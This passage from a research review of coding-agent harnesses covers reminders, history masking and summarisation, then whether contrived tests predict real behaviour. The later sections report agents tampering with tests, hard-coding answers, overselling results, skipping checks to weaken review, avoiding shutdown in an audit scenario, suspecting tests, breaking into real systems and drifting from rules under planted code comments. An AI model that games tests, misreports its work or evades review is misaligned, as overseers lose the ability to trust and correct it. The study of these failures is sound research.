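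The researchers tried a two-sentence reminder of the persona, the full persona description, and a correction that another model wrote after seeing which symptoms had faded. They added the first two either on a fixed schedule or when the ratings showed drift.

| Added text | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
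| Short reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored correction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Reminders helped, and repeating the whole description helped somewhat more than referring back to it. Waiting for signs of drift before sending a reminder had no clear advantage over sending reminders on a fixed schedule. The tailored correction did much better, but it contained new information about what had gone wrong, so it resembles a reviewer's comment more than a repeated rule.

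A repeated instruction seems to have a brief effect. Leins and colleagues showed each reminder to the model for one reply and then removed it. On the fixed schedule, average scores barely changed between two ratings when a reminder came between them, and fell by about five points when none did. Part of that difference comes from the steep early decline, before any reminders. A Claude Code reminder normally stays in the history, which might prolong its effect or might just add clutter.

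*Drift No More?* (2025) also tested reminders of the original goal, and Leins and colleagues report that these reliably reduced drift. In one of its tasks, the model had to write exactly three bullet points in a formal tone while the user kept asking for a more casual style, so success meant following the original instructions. In a coding session, a user who changes a requirement normally wants the agent to follow the new one, so a reminder of the old one would do harm.

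### Tests in coding agents

In *OPRD*, Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026) come closest to a controlled test of injected reminders. They ran Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, in a Claude Code harness on three versions of SWE-bench. After a tool result, fixed rules and a second model checked for signs of trouble and could add advice for the next step. For example, if an edit failed because the text to replace appeared in several places, the model got a reminder to retry with more of the surrounding code. With all types of advice switched on, the average share of tasks solved rose from 36.6 to 39.2 percent.

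The gain is small, about the same as that from extra training on successful coding runs (39.3 percent without reminders). It also can't be credited to repetition, because the second model was in effect supervising the first. Luo and colleagues report larger gains when they added feedback from the final tests on an earlier failed attempt, but benchmarks normally hide that feedback from the agent.

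The model often did not follow the advice. On a separate set of 200 tasks, it corrected or avoided the error after 45.8 percent of reminders. Training on coding runs and then on examples of following reminders raised this to 77.1 percent. The effect of reminders depends partly on whether the model has been trained to follow them, and a result from a small model may not apply to Claude in its own harness.

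*One Run Is Not Enough* (Renor, 2026) found no benefit from repeating facts to the agent. It tested Gemma 4 31B in a harness with a very small context limit, where compaction often removed what the agent had learned. In one version, the harness put the latest finding from a code-searching subagent back into the context after each compaction. The agent solved 47 of 98 tasks with this feature and 48 without it.

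The feature led 29 to 25 on the first 48 tasks and trailed 18 to 23 on the next 50. The combined 95 percent interval runs from 8.3 points worse to 6.3 points better, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. The feature often had nothing to add because the subagent hadn't yet found anything. On one of the three computing platforms, the extra text also raised the median first request from 2,311 to 3,966 tokens, and compactions rose from 23 to 45 over 16 tasks.

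### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have compared a current coding agent with and without the rule reminders it normally receives. OctoBench includes reminders among its sources of rules but has no version without them.

A direct test could start from recordings of long sessions. Researchers would stop each recording just before a rule applies, such as when the agent is about to commit its work, and have the model continue many times from the same history. Five versions would separate the main explanations:

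| Version | What it tests |
|---|---|
| No reminder | How often the model breaks the rule by default |
| The rule again, in a tagged reminder at the end | The full effect of a normal reminder |
| Unrelated text of the same length in the same tag | Whether any interruption changes behaviour |
| The rule twice in the system prompt | Repetition without recency |
| The rule at the end, in the system role | The effect of greater authority |

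The rule should be checkable by a program, such as a ban on changing Git's settings. Stopping the recordings after 10, 50 and 200 steps would show whether reminders matter more as the session gets longer. A sixth version could put the tagged text in a file the agent reads, to test how often the model obeys an imitation reminder.

Measuring the effect on task success would require complete runs and many more tasks. In Renor's study, 19 percent of tasks had a different outcome when the same setup ran twice. At that level of noise, an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference takes about

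(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.19 / 0.05² ≈ 600 tasks,

with one run per task in each version.

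## Does trimming or summarising the history help?

Shortening the history helps most when a session would otherwise outgrow the context window and stop. When the whole history fits, shortening it rarely changes how many tasks an agent solves, though it can lower the cost. But summaries can leave out rules the user gave earlier.

Tests on unedited histories may overstate the harm in daily use, since most production harnesses shorten the history at some point. But *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that harnesses usually summarise only when the context reaches 90 to 95 percent of the window. With a 200,000-token window, the model can receive 180,000 unedited tokens, so findings about long inputs apply to much of a long session unless the harness trims earlier.

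### Masking, compaction and subagents

Masking removes old tool results and leaves the rest of the history in place. The version that Salle and colleagues tested keeps the latest exchange and about the last 40,000 tokens of tool output, and replaces older results with a short placeholder. The tool calls stay, so the agent can still see which files it read and can open them again. Tool results are an obvious target because they take up so much space. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that tool results made up 56 percent of the context in Terminal-Bench runs with the model GLM 5.1.

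Compaction replaces the history with a summary. The harness prompts the model to summarise its work so far, then starts a new context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Some harnesses also keep the original request or the latest messages word for word. *AutoCompact* (2026) trains the model to decide when to compact, such as after finding the cause of a bug and before starting the repair.

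Subagents work in their own contexts and return only their results, which keeps other material out of the main context from the start. The user still pays for everything a subagent reads, and the main agent can't see anything the subagent left out. Salle and colleagues leave comparing subagents with compaction to future work, so it is unclear which handles long tasks better.

### A 200,000-token window fills up

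Suppose the system prompt and tool definitions take up 28,000 tokens, about as much as Claude Code's first request in May 2026, and each step adds 2,000. The context reaches 180,000 tokens after 76 steps. Of the 152,000 tokens of history, 100,000 are tool results.

The harness first masks all but the newest 40,000 tokens of tool results, which removes 60,000 tokens and cuts the context to about 120,000. Thirty steps later, the context is back to 180,000. This time the harness replaces the whole history with a 4,000-token summary, which leaves a context of 32,000. The summary stands in for 212,000 tokens of work done over 106 steps.

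| In the history | After masking | After the summary | Can the agent get it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text of auth.ts | Gone, if the agent read it early on | Gone | Yes, by reading the file again |
| The exact error from a failed test | Gone, if old | Probably shortened | Often, by running the test again |
| Why the agent rejected an earlier repair | Still there | Possibly gone | Only by working it out again |
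| The user's request not to touch the database code | Still there | Possibly gone | No, unless someone wrote it down elsewhere |

According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), summaries tend to discard exact numbers, exceptions and edge cases first. In code, those details can determine whether a repair works.

Masking also makes the next step more expensive, because changing text near the start of the history means that everything after it is no longer cached. With cached input at a tenth of the normal price, the first step after masking costs as much as 94,800 uncached tokens (2,800 for the cached opening and 92,000 for the rest), compared with 18,000 without masking. Each later step saves the equivalent of 6,000 tokens, so recovering the extra cost takes about 13 more steps. It therefore makes sense to mask a lot at once and to do so infrequently.

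### "Same Model, Different Harness"

Lewis compared two configurations of one harness, Yuj, on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The control sent the model the complete history and stopped the run when it no longer fitted in the context window. The treatment began shortening old tool results when the prompt reached half the window. It kept the newest four results in full and only the beginning and end of older ones. The limit on an older result's length halved each time its age doubled. In one run, the treatment cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512.

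In the treatment, the harness also prompted the model to try something else if it repeated a failing command or kept rereading the same material without making an edit. A few other safeguards corrected or blocked problem commands. Lewis tested all these changes together, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the shorter history and how much from the prompts to change approach.

The main model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with one attempt per task in each configuration.

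| Context window | Solved, control | Solved, treatment | Required tests repaired, control | Required tests repaired, treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 | 28% | 49% |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 | 54% | 60% |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 | 69% | 69% |

The large gain at 20,480 tokens disappeared at 262,144 tokens, where almost no run filled the window. Similarly, on 316 SWE-bench Pro tasks, the treatment raised the number solved from 31 to 72 in a 49,152-token window, but in the large window 99 were solved with the treatment and 101 with the control. Three other models also solved more of the 169 tasks with the treatment in the smallest window, and Devstral gained the most, from 22 to 53.

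In the smallest window, the treatment solved more tasks than the control but used more prompt tokens, 80.7 million compared with 37.8 million, mainly because its runs continued after the control's had stopped. It used about 1.1 million tokens per solved task, compared with the control's 0.9 million. In the large window, the treatment used about 7 percent fewer tokens per step than the control.

The control is also unusually weak, since few production harnesses stop a session when the context window is full. The experiment shows that trimming is much better than running out of space, but it doesn't compare trimming with summarising.

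### Masking compared with summarising

An early direct comparison, *The Complexity Trap* (2025), found that masking cost the least per task in four of five setups. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, it saved only $0.03 per task compared with summarising. Salle and colleagues report that the two methods solved similar shares of tasks in that study.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more combinations, running four models with five ways of handling the history while keeping the rest of the harness fixed. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved and the cost per task for the two strongest models.

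| Method | Nemotron-3 550B, 32,000-token window | Nemotron-3 550B, 128,000 | Mistral Medium 3.5, 32,000 | Mistral Medium 3.5, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 6.4%, $0.26 | 59.8%, $2.08 | 12.6%, $0.87 | 67.4%, $3.27 |
| Masking | 51.4%, $2.57 | 65.2%, $2.47 | 64.4%, $2.16 | 68.6%, $3.25 |
| Masking, with a tool to recall old results | 53.6%, $2.70 | 67.4%, $2.64 | 66.2%, $2.12 | 67.0%, $3.10 |
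| Summary | 58.4%, $1.25 | 65.8%, $2.54 | 63.2%, $2.52 | 66.6%, $3.26 |
| Masking with recall, then a summary if needed | 55.6%, $1.45 | 65.8%, $2.33 | 63.8%, $2.04 | 68.6%, $3.14 |

With the small context window, any method of shortening the history was far better than keeping all of it. Runs with the full history cost little there, but only because most of them ended early. The choice between masking and summarising mattered much less. Masking first and summarising only when necessary solved about as many tasks as the other methods and had the lowest average cost.

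The recall tool added little because the models hardly used it. In 36 of the 64 setups that offered it, no model called it.

Nguyen and colleagues compared methods on the same benchmark with a limit of only 16,000 tokens. Their own method, CliffCompaction, drops long tool results and shortens the agent's notes without rewriting them. At the next compaction, it discards the block it shortened earlier instead of shortening it again.

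| Method | Kimi K2.7 | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the oldest messages continuously | 72.8%, $0.26 | 72.9%, $0.16 |
| Summary | 70.3%, $0.18 | 70.3%, $0.12 |
| Masking, then a summary if needed | 71.0%, $0.20 | 72.7%, $0.12 |
| CliffCompaction | 71.3%, $0.19 | 72.6%, $0.12 |

The success rates are within three points of each other. Continuously dropping old messages cost more than keeping the full history ($0.24 with Kimi and $0.15 with GLM) because it kept invalidating the cache.

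A test in Claude Code is closer to daily use. Running GLM 5.3 Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the agent solved 73.0 percent of tasks at the default 200,000-token setting. When contexts peaked at about 45,000 tokens, it solved 71.0 percent with Claude Code's own summaries and 76.7 percent with CliffCompaction. Repeated runs differed by as much as 3.7 points, so this is only moderate evidence that CliffCompaction beats the built-in method.

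### CORVUS: one current copy of each file

*CORVUS* addresses outdated file copies. When the agent opens a file, the harness adds the file's name to a list instead of putting its text in the history. Before every step, the harness rereads all the listed files and places their current text at the end of the context, so the model never sees two versions of the same file.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on 573 tasks from SWE-PolyBench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

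| Model | Solved, normal history | Solved, CORVUS | Cost on SWE-PolyBench | Cost on SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.2% | 20.1% | $0.64 → $0.45 | $1.33 → $1.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 24.6% | $4.23 → $2.36 | $5.35 → $4.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.1% | 29.5% | $5.27 → $2.62 | $6.23 → $3.52 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 20.1% | 21.1% | $0.08 → $0.06 | $0.18 → $0.15 |

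Success barely changed, but the agents needed fewer steps. Sonnet 4.5 went from 45 to 28 steps per SWE-PolyBench task, which suggests that outdated copies had caused a lot of unnecessary work.

The dollar savings may not carry over to production. The Claude figures are consistent with a price of $3 per million input tokens, with no discount for cached ones. A normal history benefits greatly from that discount. But CORVUS puts new messages before the file contents, so the server has to reprocess those contents at every step.

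### Editing out mistakes between turns

Masking and summaries mainly save space. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* describes a method called AC3 that tries to remove the model's own mistakes. A separate model lists the task's requirements from the user's messages alone, then compares the assistant's earlier work with that list. If the separate model finds a problem, the version called Reset has the harness replace the conversation with the requirements, a note of what was correct and the latest user message.

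Reset raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 56.1 to 75.7 percent on 107 database tasks in which the user gave the details bit by bit, and from 83 to 92 percent on 100 Python tasks. Ordinary summaries of the same database conversations didn't help, with success rates of 53.3 and 47.7 percent in two runs. The summarising model had instructions to preserve the content, and none of its 340 summaries pointed out a mistake by the assistant, so a faithful summary can carry an error forward.

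The analysing model was easily misled too. In a single trial of another version of AC3, success on code fell from 53 to 11 percent when the model was allowed to read the assistant's messages while listing the requirements.

AC3 did not help on the telecom tasks from tau2-bench, which are closer to a coding agent's work. Three models' average scores ranged from 68 to 79 percent with the full history and from 58 to 72 percent with the best version of AC3, though chance could explain the differences. AC3 also needs extra model calls, but a version that intervened less often made 59 percent fewer of them than Reset and still gained 17.8 points on the database tasks.

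### Forgotten rules

Compaction can drop a user's instructions, and benchmarks can miss this. Salle and colleagues checked for such omissions on ProgramBench, where the opening request contains three rules against cheating. Summaries left out an average of 0.5 of these rules with Claude Opus 4.6, 1.8 with GPT-5.4 and 2.7 with GPT-5.3-Codex, even though the models were explicitly prompted to include constraints.

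On average, summaries were missing 0.9 of the rules after the first compaction and 1.9 after the tenth. A rule that drops out of one summary can't easily return in the next, but some of the increase may be because the GPT models account for a larger share of the later compactions. The agents that cheated began cheating before the first compaction, so these runs don't show that losing a rule caused it.

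In 44 real sessions from SWE-chat, the summaries kept 81 percent of users' constraints. They lost 6 percent of feature requirements, 36 percent of instructions about how to work, and 37 percent of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often infer a lost feature requirement from the code it has already written, but it can't do the same for an instruction like "don't touch the database code" that appeared only in the conversation.

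In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether losing a rule during compaction changes an agent's behaviour. An agent running gpt-oss-120b had to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had left out the rule in 28 of these.

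That message alone could have prompted some deletions. A fairer comparison is with sessions that had the same summary and message but also repeated the rule. The agent deleted emails in 13 of those 100 sessions, so the missing rule accounts for much but not all of the harm.

In the wider tests, summaries kept an average of only 17 percent of constraints, compared with 81 percent in SWE-chat. The gap is probably due in part to the tests using mostly small models to summarise, and to the constraint usually appearing only once in about 100,000 tokens of other material. When a separate model extracted the constraints and added them after the summary, more than 90 percent were kept. This step seems a sensible addition to any harness that summarises.

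### Wrong conclusions and repeated work

A summary can also turn an open or settled question into a false statement. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes one session in which an agent found a way to change how a terminal program copies text. Compaction occurred before the agent wrote any code, and afterwards the agent told the user that the change was impossible. Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from just before that compaction, using Qwen3.8-27B.

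| History after the restart | Runs that kept the original plan |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| The researchers' own compactor, which keeps all visible messages | 24 of 35 |
| The harness's default summary | 13 of 35 |
| Another rule-based compactor, which keeps only recent messages in detail | 12 of 35 |

Of the 35 default summaries, 26 stated flatly that the change couldn't be made. Some agents then treated this claim as something they had confirmed themselves. The agent had recorded its decision only in its private reasoning, which the harness leaves out when it asks for a summary. Woolford and Suzuki picked this session because compaction had gone wrong in it, so the numbers don't measure how often such failures happen.

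The compactor also has a subagent that searches the complete old record and returns only its findings. It returned the original plan in six runs, and the agent followed it in five of them. But most requests to the subagent were for old command output, not past decisions. Most agents that kept the plan worked it out again from the code.

Repeated work also shows up in step counts. When Zheng and colleagues added summaries to a normal history, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 53.5 steps per task instead of 41.5. The cost still fell from $4.57 to $3.51 because the contexts were shorter, and the success rate barely changed (39.9 and 39.5 percent).

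### Larger windows and newer models

Larger windows have made these methods less necessary for ordinary tasks. In Fan and colleagues' SWE-bench runs, increasing the window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens cut their average advantage over keeping the full history from 35.7 points to 2.7, and the share of full-history runs that overflowed fell from 79 to 9 percent.

At 2,000 tokens per step, a million-token window would be 90 percent full after about 436 steps. Most SWE-chat sessions are much shorter than that, but longer jobs can still fill a large window. When Nguyen and colleagues had Kimi K2.7 optimise graphics-card programs without compaction, 98 percent of runs filled a 256,000-token window before step 200. The resulting programs were 1.3 times as fast as the originals on average, compared with 2.2 times with CliffCompaction. Cost is another reason to trim, since a model with 900,000 tokens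 of history has to process all of them at every step.

Newer models also seem to cope better with compaction. Salle and colleagues triggered it at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, and the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed about the same. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers, with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when it came later. The comparison used only three papers, with two runs per setting, and left out runs without a valid submission. These tasks also suit compaction, because the goal never changes and the agent's progress is saved in files.

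A newer model can still lose its plan when its history is summarised. When Woolford and Suzuki repeated their test with GPT-6.1 Terra, the model kept its original approach in none of 20 runs with the default summary, but in 14 of 20 with a version of their compactor that couldn't retrieve the earlier reasoning.

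## Do tests in contrived settings predict how agents behave at work?

A contrived test can show that a model is capable of misconduct, such as tampering with a project's tests or overstating what it has done, but the evidence so far doesn't show that such tests predict how often the model does these things at work. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness, yet some developers who use the model every day say they never see it cheat. In one large collection of real sessions, about 2 percent contained a severe case of overstated success and about 2 percent contained a severe case of weakened review, while milder problems were much more common.

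A model's conduct may depend on the setting in a way that its skill doesn't. A model can't fix a bug it doesn't understand in any setting, but one that is able to cheat might do so only when the situation looks like a test, or only when it doesn't. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably in a test. A minimal harness gives the model many clues, including a one-sentence system prompt, a tidy request and a user who never replies.

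### Telling a test from real work

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures how easily a model can tell a coding test from a real session. It uses Petri, an automated auditing tool in which one model (the auditor) plays the user and makes up the tool results, while another (the target) works as a coding agent. Normally the auditor also has to write the system prompt, tool definitions and project code from scratch.

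To score an audit, the researchers paired its transcript with each of 25 real transcripts from Kissane's own use of Claude Code. They told a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that one transcript in each pair was a test and the other was real, and asked which was more realistic. The score is

realism win rate = (pairs in which the judge picked the test as more realistic) / (all pairs).

At 50 percent, the judge would be doing no better than a coin toss.

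The main audits used five debugging tasks. Each had a real bug and a test that no change to the code could satisfy, and the user asked the agent not to change the tests. An honest agent therefore has to report that it can't make the test pass. With ten audits per task, the average win rate was 4.6 percent, so the judge identified the audit about 19 times out of 20.

The researchers then gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. The win rate rose to 32.8 percent, so the judge was still right about two-thirds of the time. They also analysed the reasons the judge gave when it was right in audits based on a separate, more general debugging scenario. When the auditor had the real materials, the judge described the test as "too clean" much less often and cited artificial pressure and unrealistic users less often. It cited inconsistent tool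 results slightly more often, probably because a complicated codebase is harder for the auditor to imitate.

Real materials helped much less when the task itself was implausible. In another scenario, the agent received alerts that a newer model was about to replace it, and it could prevent the shutdown.

| Scenario | What the auditor had | Realism win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible test | Standard Petri | 4.6% |
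| Impossible test | Real prompts, tools and codebases | 32.8% |
| Shutdown | Real materials | Near 0% |
| Shutdown | A more detailed and realistic scenario | 15.0% |
| Shutdown | The rewritten scenario and real materials | 19.3% |

The shutdown scores aren't directly comparable with the scores for the impossible tests because they come from a different set of real transcripts. A third of those transcripts are harmful requests, and another third come from users in unusual or vulnerable situations. Within the shutdown scenario, though, rewriting the story clearly helped more than adding real materials.

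The method also did little for tests of flattery, where the user's messages matter most. Giving the auditor examples of real messages didn't make the messages it wrote much more convincing. This limits coding tests too, because a long session depends heavily on how the user reacts to the agent's work.

### More realistic tests, similar results

Claude Sonnet 4.5 tampered with the tests about as often in the more realistic audits as in the standard ones. Sonnet 3.7, which is known for tampering with tests, did so slightly more often in the more realistic ones, but the uncertainty was large.

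These results don't show that realism is unimportant, because with only 50 audits per version, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. If the true tampering rate were 10 percent in both versions, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 12 points about one time in 20. If the true rate were 50 percent, chance would produce a gap of more than about 20 points equally often.

Even the improved audits were usually recognisable as tests. Kissane and colleagues suggest that some models might change their behaviour only when they are at least 99 percent sure which setting they are in, and none of these audits came close to giving a model that certainty. The win rate also doesn't measure what the target believed, because the judge compared two finished transcripts side by side, while the target saw only its own situation as it developed.

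The tampering rates also don't estimate how often agents tamper at work, because every audit contained an impossible test, and if the agent behaved well, the auditor was told to try other wordings that might provoke tampering. The researchers didn't count cases where the user had given permission or pressed the agent to make the tests pass at any cost. This makes the measure of misconduct stricter but excludes a kind of pressure that real users sometimes apply.

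### Does a model behave differently when a task looks graded?

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, depended mainly on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
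|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It also believes that the wording of the tasks and the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may depend on more than the model.

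In August 2026, a programmer who used GPT-5.6 Sol almost every day couldn't recall it ever clearly cheating, whether the job was to discuss a software design or to write code. The programmer said that someone who knew only METR's results would expect the model to look for a way to cheat on every task, which would make it nearly useless.

In the programmer's explanation, AI companies train models on many automatically scored tasks, which reinforces whatever raises the score, including shortcuts nobody intended. A model might also learn to recognise such tasks, which tend to have a precise goal, a definite check at the end and no person to talk to. If the model will do anything to raise the score, but only in tasks like these, it could cheat constantly in METR's tests and almost never in a conversation about how to organise a codebase.

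This differs from evaluation awareness, because real work can also look graded. When a developer asks an agent to raise a number, the task has all the usual signs of grading, even if no one is watching. In the programmer's informal trials, the model exploited flaws in the score it was given to improve. The results were closer to what the programmer wanted when the model received the same criteria as written guidance, with no score. The programmer presented this as a hypothesis and hadn't tested it systematically.

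Critics replied that agents take shortcuts fairly regularly in ordinary coding too. One of them had told an agent to keep working until a few hundred tests passed, and later found that it had disabled some tests and hard-coded the answers to others. The programmer agreed that this happens and that what a developer sees depends on the kind of work. The two sides still disagree, mostly about how common the shortcuts are and what triggers them.

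Ryan Greenblatt describes many more problems in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based mainly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The agents often oversold their results, played down problems, or stopped early and reported that they had finished. On very hard tasks in long autonomous runs, they quite often cheated without making this clear. For example, when Opus 4.5 worked on a small research project in Claude Code with default settings, it skipped substantial parts and didn't mention this in its report. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically said right away that it hadn't.

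Greenblatt acknowledges in the essay that his work is unusual. The tasks are large and difficult, often with no easy way to check the result and no person involved for long periods. He expects far fewer of these problems when a developer works closely with an agent on typical software tasks.

| Setting | Easy to check automatically? | Does a person reply during the work? | Misconduct reported |
|---|---|---|---|
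| METR's software tasks | Yes | No | Frequent cheating |
| The programmer's design discussions | No | Yes | None noticed |
| The critic's run until all tests passed | Yes | No | Disabled tests and hard-coded answers |
| Greenblatt's large autonomous tasks | Often not | Rarely | Frequent overselling, some cheating |

The last row doesn't fit the graded-task explanation well, because many of Greenblatt's tasks had no simple score to pursue. Some runs included AI reviewers, which an agent might treat as graders. But the absence of a person explains the table at least as well as whether the task looks graded. The critic whose agent had disabled tests similarly suggested that behavior depends on whether a run is short with frequent check-ins or long with few. Task difficulty could matter too, since a model may cheat only after honest attempts fail.

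All of this evidence except METR's row is personal experience, and what people notice depends partly on how they check the work. A developer who reads every change is more likely to catch a disabled test than one who reads only the agent's summary. The accounts are still compatible, because GPT-5.6 Sol could be trustworthy in a design discussion and unreliable in an overnight run. A benchmark with hidden tests and no user is much more like the overnight run.

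### Real work that looks like a test

Models also mistake real situations for tests. When Kissane and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to rate single transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real), it sometimes confidently labelled real Claude Code sessions as tests. When it compared pairs of real transcripts, it tended to pick the harmful requests as the fake ones. Gemini 3 Pro had less of this bias, so models seem to differ in what makes them suspect a test.

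Models also show this suspicion when answering requests. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 the opening messages of real harmful conversations, the models said they suspected a test in about 1 percent of their new responses. They may have suspected it more often without saying so.

Some real work looks contrived. Developers leave agents running overnight in a loop that resends the same prompt until the task is done. Production system prompts can include urgent warnings in capital letters. A model that doesn't know today's date may treat accurate news as invented. A test with heavy pressure and no supervision may therefore closely resemble some production use, even if it looks nothing like a typical session.

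Mistaking reality for a test can have serious consequences. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that the setting was a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the setting was real.

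The effect of evaluation awareness on a test result depends on how often the model suspects a test in each setting and on what it does then. Suppose it suspects a test in a share *a* of test runs and a share *b* of real sessions. Let *m*ₛ be its rate of misconduct when it is suspicious and *m*ₙ its rate when it isn't. If nothing else differs between the two settings, then

misconduct in tests − misconduct at work = (*a* − *b*)(*m*ₛ − *m*ₙ).

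The share *a* can be very high. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96 percent of test cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The table combines that figure with a *b* of 1 percent and invented rates of misconduct.

| Effect of suspicion | Misconduct when suspicious | Misconduct otherwise | Rate in tests | Rate at work |
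|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is more careful | 1% | 3% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| The model is less careful | 3% | 1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

Concerns about evaluation awareness are usually about the first row, where a model behaves well because it expects someone to be checking. The security incidents are closer to the second row, because the models behaved recklessly when they believed nothing was real. A high rate of suspicion therefore shows that a test result may be misleading, but it doesn't show whether the result is too high or too low.

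### Rules that weaken over a session

A test with a single clean request can also miss misconduct that develops over several requests. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues tested this in OpenCode in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026). They put one rule in the project's AGENTS.md file and gave the agent 12 coding requests in random order, each of which forced it to either follow or break the rule.

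The rules came from three pairs of competing values: usefulness of data and privacy, convenience and security, and efficiency and security. For each pair, the rule favoured one value in some runs and the other value in the rest. In half of the experiments, the code included comments arguing against the rule, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice that auditors had found a legal violation. Each of three models completed ten runs of each combination, for a total of 360 runs.

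One rule, for example, required the agent to send user records to an analytics system without anonymising them, under an authorised agreement. GPT-5 mini broke this rule almost every time when the comments warned about privacy law, and never when the comments were absent.

| Rule | What the comments favoured | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok Code Fast 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't anonymise records | Privacy | Broke it almost always | Broke it often | Some violations, apparently unintended |
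| Put test passwords in the code | Security | Broke it more over time | Broke it more over time | No clear deliberate drift |
| Skip repeated identity checks | Security | Broke it every time by the ninth request | Rarely broke it | Broke it in one run of ten |
| Anonymise records | Usefulness of data | Almost never broke it | Almost never broke it | Broke it deliberately in some cases |

GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 gave up rules that conflicted with privacy or security much more readily than rules that protected privacy or security. Saebo and colleagues call this asymmetric drift. Grok Code Fast 1 showed the opposite pattern on privacy. It told the user that it was exporting complete records because they were more useful for training models.

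Some of these violations may not count as misconduct, since many developers would welcome an agent that refuses to put passwords in code. But the agent often broke the rule without knowing whether the comment was true. Anyone able to edit the code could have written the comment, so an attacker could invent a security concern to stop an agent from following legitimate instructions.

The change over time matters most for benchmark design. A model judge that looked for deliberate violations of the identity-check rule found none by GPT-5 mini at the first request, but the violation rate reached 100 percent by the ninth. A test that stopped after one request would have missed the problem. The requests came in random order, so a few especially difficult ones at the end can't explain the rise.

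The experiment can't separate the effect of a longer history from the effect of repeated exposure to the comments, because both increased together. Without comments, some models also violated the password rule more often as the history grew, but the model judge didn't classify these violations as deliberate. The projects were small, all the rules involved safety, and the researchers made the choices artificially clear-cut so that a program could detect violations. The setting is therefore also contrived, although its harness and repeated requests are more realistic than those in most benchmarks.

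### Overselling and weakened review in real sessions

Researchers can avoid the problem of realism by examining work that agents have already done. The research lab Transluce looked for two behaviours in 8,600 coding sessions from SWE-chat and from its own staff's use of coding agents.

Overselling means giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supports, when an accurate report was possible. For example, an agent might report that tests pass without running them. This still counts as overselling if the agent later corrects itself. An agent weakens review, which Transluce calls monitor evasion, when it reduces scrutiny of its own work without the user's permission, such as by skipping a required review. This counts even if the agent tells the user what it did.

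A case was severe if it was blatant and persistent or apparently deliberate, or if it had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into live use. Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions using detailed written criteria, which Transluce had refined by checking samples by hand and having GPT-5.6 Sol argue against the severe verdicts. In SWE-chat, 1.8 percent of sessions had severe overselling and 1.9 percent had severe weakening of review.

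The second figure depends heavily on one user, whose sessions contained almost half of the severe cases of weakened review. This may be because that user had unusually explicit review rules for the agents to break. For everyone else, the rate was probably closer to 1 percent. Many other sessions had no review process to weaken, so the rate would be higher if it counted only sessions that had one.

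The judge could also miss misconduct. An omission, such as never starting a required review, is harder for the judge to find than a false statement, because finding it means checking the whole transcript. Transluce marked a case as severe only when the transcript alone gave strong evidence, and the judge couldn't inspect the finished code. The figures are therefore more likely to leave out severe cases than to include many doubtful ones.

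In the transcripts that Transluce read, agents often described skipping a check as pragmatic, especially when they considered the change small. That looks more like overeagerness to finish than a plan to deceive. Agents also skipped checks in projects whose instruction files required them, so evaluators can't assume that adding such a file to a test would stop them.

### What developers object to

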